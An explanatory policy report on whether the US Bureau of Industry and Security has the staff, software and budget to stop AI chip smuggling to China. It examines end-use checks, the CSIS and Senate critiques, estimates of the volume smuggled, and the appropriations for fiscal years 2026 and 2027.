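# Does the US Bureau of Industry and Security have enough staff and money to stop AI chip smuggling?

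## How the Bureau polices chip exports, and where its inspections fall short

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use items, meaning products, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It writes the Export Administration Regulations, decides on licence applications and investigates people who ship goods without a required licence. Since October 2022 its controls have covered the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence systems, and the small agency is responsible for keeping those chips out of China. Members of Congress, outside analysts and the Bureau's own leaders say it has too few people to catch smugglers. Others blame the rules, the penalties or those leaders' decisions.

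The argument for requiring a licence is military. States can use the supercomputers and AI systems that advanced chips power to develop weapons and run surveillance, and the 2022 rule was meant to preserve an American lead in these technologies, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but BIS can control their export through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. In 2025 BIS also restricted the H20, which the American designer Nvidia had until then been able to export without a licence, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025.

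Diversion means sending a controlled item to a buyer, place or use that the rules do not allow. To get AI chips into China, a smuggler can register a shell company in a third country where the exporter may lawfully sell, then order servers in that company's name, giving a local office or data centre as the destination. The company looks like a plausible customer to the seller. Once the servers arrive, the company repacks them and sends them on to China. A working data centre is better cover than an empty office because it has a plausible use for thousands of processors and room to house them. Customers in China can also rent its machines over the internet, without any hardware being shipped there.

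In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to unlawfully export $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through shell companies, or "cut-out companies", in South-East Asia. BIS calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

### Who does what inside the Bureau

A count of all BIS staff overstates the number who chase smugglers, because many work on licences or supply chains. Engineers and analysts in Export Administration judge licence applications together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, in 62 days on average. Export Enforcement looks for violations. In *Export Controls* (2025), GAO, the audit agency of Congress, counted 218 funded positions in Export Administration and 247 in Export Enforcement in fiscal year 2024. Kessler (2026),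 the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that Export Enforcement had 299 by July 2026. A separate office, created in 2022, deals with foreign technology in American supply chains and received more than half of the positions that BIS gained between 2013 and 2024.

Export Enforcement's criminal investigators, called special agents, execute warrants and make arrests. They work mostly in the United States, from nine field offices and from desks inside FBI offices. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, published in June 2025, puts their number at about 150. Analysts, officially called export compliance specialists, read shipping records and intelligence to decide which foreign buyers should be visited. Export control officers, based in US embassies and consulates, visit those buyers and deal with the host government.

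The investigators also rely on Export Administration. Before anyone can prosecute a shipment, an engineer has to determine that the chip needed a licence for its destination, and may have to testify to that in court. In mid-2025, 33 technical staff made these determinations for about 150 investigators.

### One end-use check, from start to finish

An end-use check is a visit to a foreign buyer to confirm that it is genuine and that the goods are where they should be. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's audit *Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) divides the procedure into five steps, from targeting to follow-up. To illustrate the steps, suppose that an American manufacturer has shipped 400 AI servers to a young company in Malaysia.

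An analyst has to pick that shipment out of millions. BIS issues targeting priorities every year, and the analyst searches export filings, licence records and intelligence reports for transactions that fit them. Analysts do much of this by hand in spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". The auditors interviewed the eight analysts who chose the Russia-related checks of fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Most gave no sign of using the official priorities, and one did not know them. One analyst searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Whether the Malaysian servers are chosen for a check could therefore depend on which analyst does the search.

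While a licence application is pending, BIS can order a pre-licence check, in which the officer finds out whether the buyer exists and is fit to receive the goods. In this case the servers have already left, so the visit is a post-shipment verification. The analyst notifies the Malaysian government, the company or both, and the officer arranges a date with the embassy's help, so the company usually knows about the visit in advance.

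Before the visit, the analyst tries to get the paperwork from the exporter: any licence and its conditions, the air waybill, the invoice, a product description and perhaps photographs. At the site, the officer checks whether the firm is what it claims to be, whether the 400 servers arrived and whether they are still there. The officer then writes a trip report and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A favourable rating means the buyer is using the goods as the rules require. An unfavourable one means the officer found signs of a violation, such as servers in another firm's hands. The officer recommends "unverified" if the officer could not finish the check because the company refused entry, could not be found or could not account for the goods.

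After an unfavourable rating, the analyst must open an investigative lead and put the company on an internal watch list, which triggers closer scrutiny of later licence applications that name it. After an unverified rating, the company also goes on the watch list, and the analyst may nominate it for the Unverified List, a public list of parties whose good faith BIS could not confirm. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a company on the Unverified List, and each shipment to it needs a special statement, according to Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*. The stricter Entity List bars exporters from sending controlled items to a listed company without a licence. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State jointly decide on additions to the Entity List.

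Special agents from the nearest BIS field office also visit the American seller to find out what it knew, since a knowing violation can bring heavier penalties. If the evidence is good enough, they take the case to the Justice Department. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, a case usually takes four to five years from opening to closing. Of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases that BIS opened in the two years under review, only seven had closed.

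BIS also loses much of the value of a visit when it fails to follow up. The auditors examined 94 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus. In 15 of them, the company was never added to the watch list, and in another it was added 706 days after the check closed. BIS put parties from only eight of the 94 on the Unverified List. One buyer, supposedly in Hong Kong, did not answer the request for a visit and had no premises there. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

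### How many checks, and what they find

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its annual report, up from just over 1,440 in 60 countries the year before. GAO puts the 2013 total at 1,033. Of the 2025 checks, 54 took place before a licence decision and the other 1,786, or 97 per cent, after the goods had shipped. Export control officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. These totals cover all controlled items, not only AI chips.

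A senior enforcement official told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in June 2024 that about 25 per cent of checks end as unfavourable or unverified. That figure combines discovered violations with failed visits, so it does not mean that a quarter of buyers were caught cheating. Of the 676 Russia-related checks in the Inspector General's audit, 38 (under 6 per cent) were unfavourable and 94 (14 per cent) were unverified. In its reply to the auditors, BIS said nearly 20 per cent had "unfavorable outcomes", a figure it could reach only by counting both categories. Neither the 25 per cent figure nor the 20 per cent figure applies to exports in general, because analysts try to select suspicious shipments for checks.

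### What a visit cannot establish

Export control officers have no police powers abroad and can't carry out a check without the host government's consent. Since October 2022, if a government is still blocking a check 60 days after the company was put on the Unverified List, BIS begins proceedings to add the company to the Entity List, according to Diaz Trade Law's summary of the policy. This gives the company a reason to press its government to allow the check.

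BIS approved many more post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong after the new policy. It approved 62 in fiscal year 2022, which ended a week before the policy. It approved 238 in fiscal year 2023 and 174 in 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's audit *Enforcement Efforts to Combat China's Military-Civilian Fusion Strategy* (2026). The policy probably explains some of the increase, but China also dropped its pandemic restrictions in December 2022, which would have made visits easier anyway.

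Even the higher figures are small compared with the volume of trade. China and Hong Kong received almost 1.8 million US exports in fiscal year 2024, so the 174 checks amount to about one for every ten thousand exports. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, arguing that most exports fall outside its jurisdiction or pose no security risk. That is a fair point, so the ratio can't be used as the odds that a shipment of AI servers will be checked. Those odds depend on how well the analysts choose which shipments to check.

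Even with full access, the officer sees only one site on one day. The Malaysian company in the example can show 400 servers, ship them out a few days later, and keep its favourable rating until an officer returns. With advance notice, a company can also borrow machines or fill the racks with cheaper ones in similar casings, and an officer who does not check serial numbers or open the cases may miss it. If the real user is a customer in China who logs in remotely, the officer will still find all 400 servers in place and working.

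The method also reaches only buyers BIS already knows about. Analysts find their targets mainly in shipping and licensing records, so they start from names that exporters have filed. The records have no such entry for a server that left the United States under a false description, or for one that the first buyer resold for cash. An officer who visits the first buyer can learn that the goods are gone, but often not where they went.

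Each export control officer has an assigned region, and countries outside those regions get even less coverage. BIS sends Sentinel teams to those countries, pairs of agents who fly in and make 25 to 30 quick checks in a week. Five or six checks a day might be manageable for trading company offices, but that pace leaves little time to inspect a hall full of servers. The Sentinel programme has no budget line of its own. Officials told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that, as of 2024, BIS could check a country outside the officers' regions only once every two to three years. The subcommittee concluded that Congress had given the Bureau too little money.

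Money does not explain every gap. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed the 642 checks BIS approved for China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024 and found 99 still open in the case system. In 23 of them, nobody had made the visit. The goods in those 23 cases were worth about $1.75 million in total, less than many single orders of AI servers, so the cases are evidence about the Bureau's habits more than about large chip losses. In most of the other 76, the officer had done the work, but an analyst had not rated the result and passed it on. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a consequence, analysts had opened no investigative lead in five cases and had left Chinese parties off the watch list in 13.

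Managers learned of these problems from the auditors, who blamed weak supervision. One supervisor pointed to software that sends no reminders about overdue checks. More officers in Beijing would not have helped with a visit that nobody was tracking, but more analysts might have, since BIS attributed the late watch-list entries in the Russia audit to heavy workload. The Bureau accepted both recommendations of the China audit but rejected the finding that it had not taken adequate action, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement.

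### The officers abroad

In December 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported, based on a briefing six months earlier, that BIS had 11 export control officers abroad and one analyst in Canada. The Bureau's June 2025 budget request listed 12 officers, in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. Kessler gave a House subcommittee the same number that month, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The Senate report had placed officers in all of these locations except Ottawa, so BIS had most likely begun counting its Canadian analyst as an officer and had not expanded the network.

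In July 2026 Kessler asked Congress for money to raise the number of "enforcement officials stationed overseas" from 25 to 65. That term is looser than "export control officers" but appears to mean the same kind of official. *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the request as 40 more export control officers, which matches the increase. Mondaq's legal commentary *More Guards, No Guides* also refers to the existing 25 as export control officers.

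It is much less certain that 25 people were working abroad. Kessler's phrase suggests that they were, but he gave the number in a budget comparison, directly after one between 299 and 669 positions, and a position is a job that the budget pays for, filled or not. The timing also suggests that BIS was still filling new posts. In February 2026 the head of Export Enforcement, Peters (2026), thanked Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* for recent extra money and spoke of hiring as still to come. In May the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General wrote that Congress had "recently" funded the hiring of export control officers to close gaps in coverage. It is safest to describe the 25 as funded positions for export control officers, an unknown number of them vacant. Comparing 25 with the earlier 12 as if both were headcounts probably overstates the growth.

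Before the new money, BIS had thin coverage of South-East Asia and Australia. In both 2024 and 2025, its only South-East Asian post was in Singapore, and it had none in Australia. BIS did not say how many officers it had in each city, so a single officer may have covered the whole area, but the official lists do not confirm this.

If 12 officers made 88 per cent of the 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, they made about 1,620, or 135 each. That average covers every kind of buyer, including many small firms that an officer can visit in a morning.

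Data centres take longer to inspect. Suppose an officer works 230 days a year and spends half of them on visits and the rest on reports, licence queries and meetings with the host government. If each data centre takes two days, one to travel and one on site, the officer can visit 57 a year. If matching serial numbers takes a second day on site, the total falls to 38. In a region with 100 data centres, one officer would inspect each about once every 21 months with one day on site, or every 31 or 32 months with two, and would have no time left for any other kind of buyer. If BIS has filled all 25 officer posts, officers working at the 2025 average would make nearly 3,400 checks a year, roughly twice as many as the 12 officers made.

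## The argument that the Bureau is too small: Gregory Allen, the Senate inquiry and their allies

Gregory Allen worked on AI policy at the Defense Department before he joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. On 30 November 2022, less than two months after BIS imposed the first AI chip controls, he, Emily Benson and William Reinsch published the CSIS paper *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*. Their case for a larger budget began with the software BIS analysts used, and their request for more agents followed from it.

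### Allen's case

The three authors interviewed more than 50 people, including current and former BIS officials, executives of companies that BIS regulates and technology experts. Nearly all complained about the Bureau's computers. Several said the main trade database was so unreliable that running the same search twice in a row could return different records. The Commerce Department's own data covered only direct exports from the United States, so analysts could not use them to trace goods that a buyer in a third country had resold. One interviewee estimated that enforcement officers spent 80 per cent of their time looking for data and 20 per cent analysing it.

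The authors wrote that "relatively modest investments" could make analysts 5 to 10 times more productive, but they did not show how they reached that range. If the interviewee's estimate is right, software that reversed the two shares would give analysts four times as many hours for analysis. To reach even the low end of the range, they would also have to get more done in each hour. That is plausible for matching names across databases, but harder to believe for preparing the evidence package behind an Entity List nomination, which takes weeks or months and includes judging whether foreign suppliers could replace the American ones.

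Most of the proposed tools would link records that analysts now compare by hand. Entity resolution software compares addresses, telephone numbers, owners and email accounts to check whether two names belong to the same firm. It might show that a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe shares a telephone number with a company that supplies engines to the Russian military. A knowledge graph, a database built around the links between people, companies and shipments, could connect an American export to a likely re-export from a third country. Other software would alert an analyst if a Chinese company bought a customer after BIS had licensed exports to that customer. A person would investigate whatever the software flagged. Such tools would probably expose a careless front company quickly, but would have difficulty detecting one whose directors and addresses had no recorded link to China.

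CSIS priced the technology at $25 million a year for five years, to cover data sets, a platform to combine them, specialist analysts and training. It took that figure from conversations with officials, vendors and people who had built comparable systems for other agencies, and it published no itemised costing. It added $18.4 million a year for 48 enforcement positions, because better software would identify more suspects and the analysts were already finding more than the existing staff could inspect. Another $1.2 million for secure office space brought the total to $44.6 million a year. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, and Accrete AI, which sells AI software, paid for the work. Accrete had an obvious interest in a recommendation that the government buy AI software, though the complaints about the old systems still look accurate.

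Allen (2023) applied the argument to AI chips in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, his April testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China. A diverted chipmaking machine is hard to hide because it is large and needs years of servicing from its manufacturer. He said chips are where China "most flagrantly attempts to evade" the controls, and he repeated the claim of a 5- to 10-fold gain. In *Advanced Technology*, his September testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Allen (2023) asked for the same sums but promised only "significant improvements in analyst productivity". He gave no reason for the change, but his evidence supports only the weaker wording.

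Gregory Allen's 2024 CSIS essay, *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, compared the Bureau's fewer than 600 employees and budget of just under $200 million with at least eight Chinese chip-smuggling networks. The news site The Information had identified the networks, each of which had handled deals worth more than $100 million. This compares a budget with turnover, and the value of the goods in a deal is a poor guide to how many investigators it takes to break the network behind it. Allen also wanted American intelligence agencies to resume the help they gave export enforcement in the Cold War, and allied governments to put more resources into their own controls.

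### What the Senate inquiry added

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations checked the complaints about BIS's computer systems by asking for a demonstration. In August 2024, almost two years after the CSIS interviews, the subcommittee's staff found that all the problems remained. The core systems dated from 2006. A licensing officer could search for only one company at a time, and a search for a name ending in "Inc." could miss the same firm filed under "Incorporated". To get a complete answer, several analysts ran overlapping searches and merged the results in Excel. Investigators had a separate case system that could not search the text of its stored documents.

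The inquiry had begun in September 2023 as an investigation of a different problem, the American chips that kept turning up in Russian weapons. The subcommittee, chaired by the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, examined Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments because researchers had repeatedly found their products in weapons recovered in Ukraine. Over 15 months its staff read thousands of pages of records from the four companies and BIS, collected data on exports to Russia and ten possible transit countries, and questioned officials. Only the majority staff signed the resulting report.

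Citing a letter from BIS itself, they concluded that the budget for core export control work had been essentially flat since 2010 after inflation. Over roughly the same period, the number of licences had doubled, from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023. They also cited a 58 per cent rise in American goods exports, but that figure, unlike the budget figure, is not adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2023, so real exports grew by much less than 58 per cent. Licence numbers are an imperfect measure too, since investigators do not handle applications, and the number of applications had fallen back by 2025. The best evidence of a larger mandate is the new rules on Huawei, Russia and advanced chips that BIS has had to enforce since 2020.

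BIS told the subcommittee that it needed about $75 million more a year, plus a one-time $100 million for its computers. That is well above what Allen had asked for. The subcommittee called the Bureau's request "a relatively modest sum" and urged Congress to fund it, but did not publish its own cost estimate.

Half of the findings had little to do with money. BIS publishes guidance on how companies should check their customers but does not require them to follow it, and none of the four chipmakers fully did. Between the start of fiscal year 2022 and May 2024, BIS reviewed the compliance plans of only four semiconductor-related companies, which did not include any of these chipmakers. Officials defended the voluntary approach as quicker and more flexible than regulation. They also worried that the subcommittee's requests for records would make companies less willing to cooperate, which the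 subcommittee took as a sign that BIS had grown too dependent on companies' goodwill. The subcommittee concluded that BIS already had the power to make such reviews compulsory and to punish violations more severely.

The findings on computers and officers also apply to AI chips bound for China, because the same systems and many of the same people serve both tasks. BIS may have been less able to police exports to China, since Congress had provided extra money for Ukraine-related enforcement that the Bureau could not spend on diversion to China. A former official had also told a House committee that BIS employed one person proficient in Mandarin during the official's time there.

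The findings on company compliance apply less well to AI chips. The subcommittee did not examine Nvidia, which designs most of the AI chips that smugglers want, or the firms that build Nvidia's chips into servers. Many of the chips found in Russian weapons are cheap parts that distributors sell in enormous numbers, while an AI server can cost several hundred thousand dollars. CSIS noted that authorities can generally track large, expensive goods that need servicing more easily than cheap ones sold in bulk. A server maker ought therefore to know its customers better than a seller of microcontrollers does. The subcommittee relied mainly on newspaper reporting for its account of chip smuggling into China.

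Even on Russia, lack of money does not explain everything the subcommittee found. The four companies' exports to Armenia, a suspected transit country, rose nearly twelvefold from 2021 to 2023. BIS made five end-use checks there in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and none in Georgia. It could have made more with more officers, but it also could have shifted to Armenia and Georgia some of the well over a thousand Russia-related checks it made elsewhere in those two years.

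### Who else wants a larger Bureau

Some groups that usually want the government to spend less also support more money for BIS. In April 2023 Samuel Hammond, then an economist at the Lincoln Network, asked House appropriators to grant the full $222.4 million that the Biden administration had requested (Hammond 2023, *Funding the Bureau of Industry and Security*). He also wanted the Commerce Department and GAO to assess how many people BIS needed, since the 247 enforcement positions in the request might be too few. The Lincoln Network, a technology policy group, later became the Foundation for American Innovation. A later essay from the foundation made better technology the top priority and suggested that Congress could let BIS charge for some licence applications, so that its income would rise with its workload.

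Dorsey (2025), writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, endorsed the Trump administration's funding request for fiscal year 2026 in *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. Dorsey noted that BIS had 585 employees while the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, had 2,278. The two agencies do such different work that this comparison is weak evidence that BIS is understaffed. The endorsement is still informative because Dorsey presents BIS as an exception in a period of cuts, although Heritage broadly supports the president who made the request.

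Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), an AI policy advocacy group, asked for $31.4 million more. It wanted the Bureau to have a stronger presence abroad, particularly in Taiwan, along with modern software and more analysis of how foreign customers rent American computing power. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) later supported the much larger increase proposed for fiscal year 2027, chiefly for enforcement officers and new systems.

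These groups drew on the CSIS report rather than each investigating the Bureau independently. The 2024 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the report for its claim about old technology, the Foundation for American Innovation repeats the detail about Google searches and spreadsheets, and the Senate staff set out to recheck CSIS's findings. Their agreement shows how persuasive Allen's case has been, but it adds little evidence beyond the original interviews and the Senate demonstration.

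The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, did gather its own evidence. Its researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist had been warning about chip smuggling since 2023. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), they named three causes of the smuggling: the Bureau's lack of resources, Chinese buyers' disregard for American law and the superiority of American chips. A larger budget came last among their six recommendations, after measures such as rewards for whistleblowers.

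They also estimated that smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much on their operations as BIS could spend on enforcing the chip controls. That ratio is less convincing because they counted the smugglers' likely profits as money available for evading the law and used an enforcement budget of $55 million for 2024. Hammond's testimony gives $93.5 million as the request for export enforcement that year, though CNAS may have counted a narrower set of activities.

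*Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), on the website of the AI laboratory Anthropic, summarises the company's submission to the Commerce Department. Its third recommendation is to increase funding for export enforcement, but it doesn't specify a sum. Anthropic stands to gain commercially from stricter enforcement because the controls limit the chips that Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek can buy. It also has reason for caution, because the Commerce Department has since ordered restrictions on foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's own models, according to Just Security. OpenAI does not appear to have made a similar public request for BIS. When OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House science office that October, it emphasised the supply of electricity.

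### How many chips get through

Grunewald and Fist now think the problem is much larger than they once did. CNAS (2023) expected that a determined effort could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year. Their 2025 paper put the figure for 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. To reach that figure, they estimated how many sellers were active and how much each one sold, added the chips that front companies posing as cloud providers might divert, and ran the calculation many times with different values. They took the inputs from press investigations and online listings. They found 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips or servers, some of them probably fake.

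*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a newer and even higher estimate. It puts the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These equivalents measure computing power, so one newer processor can count as more than one H100. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

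Epoch AI began with nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists had described as diverted or missing. About nine-tenths of these come from two cases, the Super Micro prosecution and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap between the number of chips the company imported and the number Nvidia later counted in its data centres.

Epoch then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It used a central value of about 25 per cent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the allegations were true, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of about 375,000, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply 3 million. Extra investigators are supposed to raise the detection rate, but nobody knows what it is today.

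### Would more staff mean less smuggling?

Supporters of a larger Bureau argue that its mandate grew but its budget did not, and that chips are being smuggled on a large scale. They conclude that more staff would reduce smuggling.

The first premise is secure. The second holds for the core work up to 2024, and even requested budget increases could be smaller than they looked. CSIS calculated that, of the extra $66 million the Biden administration sought for fiscal year 2023, $36 million was for a new programme on foreign technology imports and $23 million only offset inflation. The third premise holds despite the uncertainty in the estimates, because even the low end of Epoch's range is a serious amount of smuggling.

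The conclusion does not follow from these three premises, which could all be true even if smugglers replaced front companies faster than a much larger BIS could close them. Allen's own evidence shows that this is a real possibility. When BIS lists a shell company, its owners create another, and his interviewees said that the Russian or Chinese military could set one up in days, while BIS might need years to uncover it.

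More staff would almost certainly mean more checks and investigations, since officials told the Senate subcommittee that they would make significantly more visits if they could hire more officers. More investigations would probably catch more smugglers, though how many more depends on the choice of targets. It is less certain still that fewer chips would then reach China, because other smugglers can take over the trade as long as it is profitable.

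The profit from smuggling depends partly on the rules. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000, and attributes some of the growth to tighter controls that made smuggling more profitable. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally in about three months after the United States restricted the H20. A change of that size in either direction could easily hide the effect of a few dozen new investigators.

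The strongest evidence for hiring more agents is that known smuggling is concentrated in a few schemes. If a handful of schemes move most of the chips, ending one a year earlier could stop tens of thousands of processors. In the Super Micro case, BIS held shipments to the front company long before prosecutors announced charges. More agents might have shortened that interval, but prosecutors may also have needed the time to build their case. No published evidence distinguishes between the two explanations.

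BIS could test the claim properly by checking a random sample of chip buyers each year and comparing the rate of diversion before and after it posts more officers to a region. It cannot use its present checks for this because they target suspicious buyers.

Some of the Bureau's output also depends on decisions that staffing does not explain. A former official told CSIS that thousands of parties belonged on the Entity List but were missing because BIS lacked the resources to research them. As of July 2026, however, BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global. It had added parties in earlier years, when it had less money.

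At a House hearing in May 2023, two former BIS officials had already disagreed about how much money mattered, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears*. Kevin Wolf, by then an export control lawyer, called for "at least a doubling" of the budget and suggested Congress consider quadrupling the Bureau's resources. He wanted data analysts and many more people to follow up leads. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting under secretary who had also gone into private practice, thought BIS needed "a complete culture shift on the licensing side" more than it needed resources. She said enforcement officials took security seriously, but licensing officials were "pro-business" and approved too many exports to China.

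BIS figures are consistent with her description but don't prove it. In fiscal year 2021 the Bureau approved 86 per cent of the applications it processed and denied 1.7 per cent, but exporters who expect a refusal may never apply. Her objection also applies more to legal sales than to smuggling. A smuggler who orders servers through a Malaysian shell company does not apply for a licence to send them to Shenzhen, so a stricter licensing culture would do little to stop him. Legal sales have been large, however. Epoch estimates that China imported H20 chips equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the 2025 restriction. Nikakhtar gave a good reason to doubt that money alone would keep advanced chips out of China, but she did not show that BIS had enough investigators.

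At the hearing, Wolf also asked for an office in the Commerce Department to measure what export controls achieve, like the one the Treasury had recently set up for sanctions. Its findings would help to settle the argument over the Bureau's size. He said too many decisions rested on "gut and anecdote and partial data".

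## What was asked for and what Congress gave, 2025 to 2026

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Bureau had an annual budget of $191 million, which Congress set for fiscal year 2024 and repeated for 2025. GAO found that the Bureau's funding had roughly doubled since 2013, and about $58 million of the growth came in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Descriptions of the budget as flat are accurate only for core export control work, after adjusting for inflation.

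Congress had labelled $20 million of the $191 million as emergency spending. That label keeps money outside the usual budget limits, but an agency can't spend it until the president agrees to the label. In March 2025 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, froze billions of dollars of emergency spending across the government, according to the trade magazine Export Compliance Manager (2025). The freeze covered the Bureau's $20 million, more than a tenth of its budget. The Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, wrote to Vought about the freeze on 26 March.

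It is unclear whether the White House ever released the money. Peters told Congress that Export Enforcement received $87 million in fiscal year 2025, about $1 million more than the year before. If Export Enforcement had that full amount to spend, either the White House released the money or other parts of BIS absorbed the loss. In its next budget request, BIS asked Congress to drop the emergency label, which would prevent the White House from withholding money in the same way.

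### The requests and the bills

That request, published in June 2025, was for the largest increase in the Bureau's history. The administration asked for an even larger increase in April 2026. The sums below are in millions of dollars and cover the whole Bureau.

| Fiscal year | President's request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 303 | 303 | 211 | 235 |
| 2027 | 450 | 450 | 414.2 | None by 5 December 2026; a stopgap law continues the 2026 rate |

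For fiscal year 2026, the House bill matched the request, but the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed only $20 million more than the existing budget. The committee approved its bill by 19 votes to 10 on 17 July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The two chambers settled on $235 million, which the trade lawyer Torres (2026) gives as the enacted level in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The compromise passed in January 2026, by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

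BIS received $44 million of the $112 million increase it had requested. Most of it went to enforcement, whose budget rose from $86 million to $122 million. BIS had wanted 226 more enforcement positions, including 193 special agents, but it gained only 52, raising the total from 247 to 299.

The two chambers are much closer for fiscal year 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* summarises a House measure that would give BIS the full $450 million requested, 91.5 per cent more than in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarises a draft dated 12 November 2026 that would give BIS 92 per cent of the request. Appropriators in both chambers now propose a very large increase, so the immediate obstacle is that Congress has not passed a budget.

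Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October under a stopgap law that funds agencies at the previous year's rate. The House passed it on 1 September, according to ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026), and it expires on 11 December. The text published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), makes exceptions for several agencies, including the Census Bureau and the FBI, but not for BIS. It also requires agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" needed to continue their work. BIS can fill posts that the 2026 budget covers, but it can't count on money for hundreds of new ones.

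Another stopgap is likely. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the appropriations committee, expected one lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The administration has reportedly suggested 31 March. It has also sent Congress a 12-page list of programmes it wants to receive extra money during the stopgap, including missile defence and NASA's return to the moon. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) summarises the list without mentioning BIS, though BIS could be in the full document.

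A delay until 31 March would take up half the fiscal year, and at the 2026 rate BIS would have spent about $117 million by then. If Congress then enacted the Senate figure, BIS would have nearly $300 million to spend in the remaining six months, two and a half times its present rate. BIS could probably spend some of that later, since Congress has let it keep part of its budget beyond the end of the year ($76 million of the $191 million, for example). The delay would still push most of the hiring into late 2027 or beyond.

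### What the 2027 money would buy

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the request would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and enforcement positions from 299 to 669. Funded posts for enforcement officials abroad would rise from 25 to 65. The request would also add $11.7 million for technical staff in Export Administration and $20 million for investigations of whether imports threaten national security, which are the basis for many of the president's tariffs.

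The Commerce Department wanted 290 more agents and 23 support specialists for nearly $152 million, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg also lists 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases. These total 370, the whole increase in enforcement positions, so the 40 officials abroad must be counted within them. Some or all of the 40 are probably among the 290 agents, and the number of new investigators in the United States could be closer to 250.

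Each new enforcement position would cost about $480,000 in the first year. This is far more than a salary, so it presumably also covers equipment, offices, travel and data systems. The request would more than double the enforcement unit in one year, but it is modest compared with what Kessler argued for. He said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", and even a tenfold increase would mean about 3,000 positions.

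### Is the workload as heavy as it looks?

In the summary of its June 2025 request, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that each agent handled an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, "far above comparable agencies". Later in the request, it put the average at 23 cases per field agent and said that FBI and Homeland Security Investigations special agents who work on similar export cases typically have 6 to 10 each. BIS did not explain why its two averages differ or where it got the other agencies' figures. Kessler repeated the comparison in 2026 without giving figures or naming the agencies.

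Agents may have many open cases because they receive too many or because cases take a long time to close. A BIS case usually lasts four to five years. An agent who opened only five a year and closed each after four and a half years would have about 23 open at any time. Some would need daily work, while others would be waiting for a foreign government's reply or a prosecutor's decision. BIS and the FBI may also count cases differently. BIS can settle a case itself with an administrative fine, but the FBI cannot bring administrative cases, and several FBI agents may share one large investigation.

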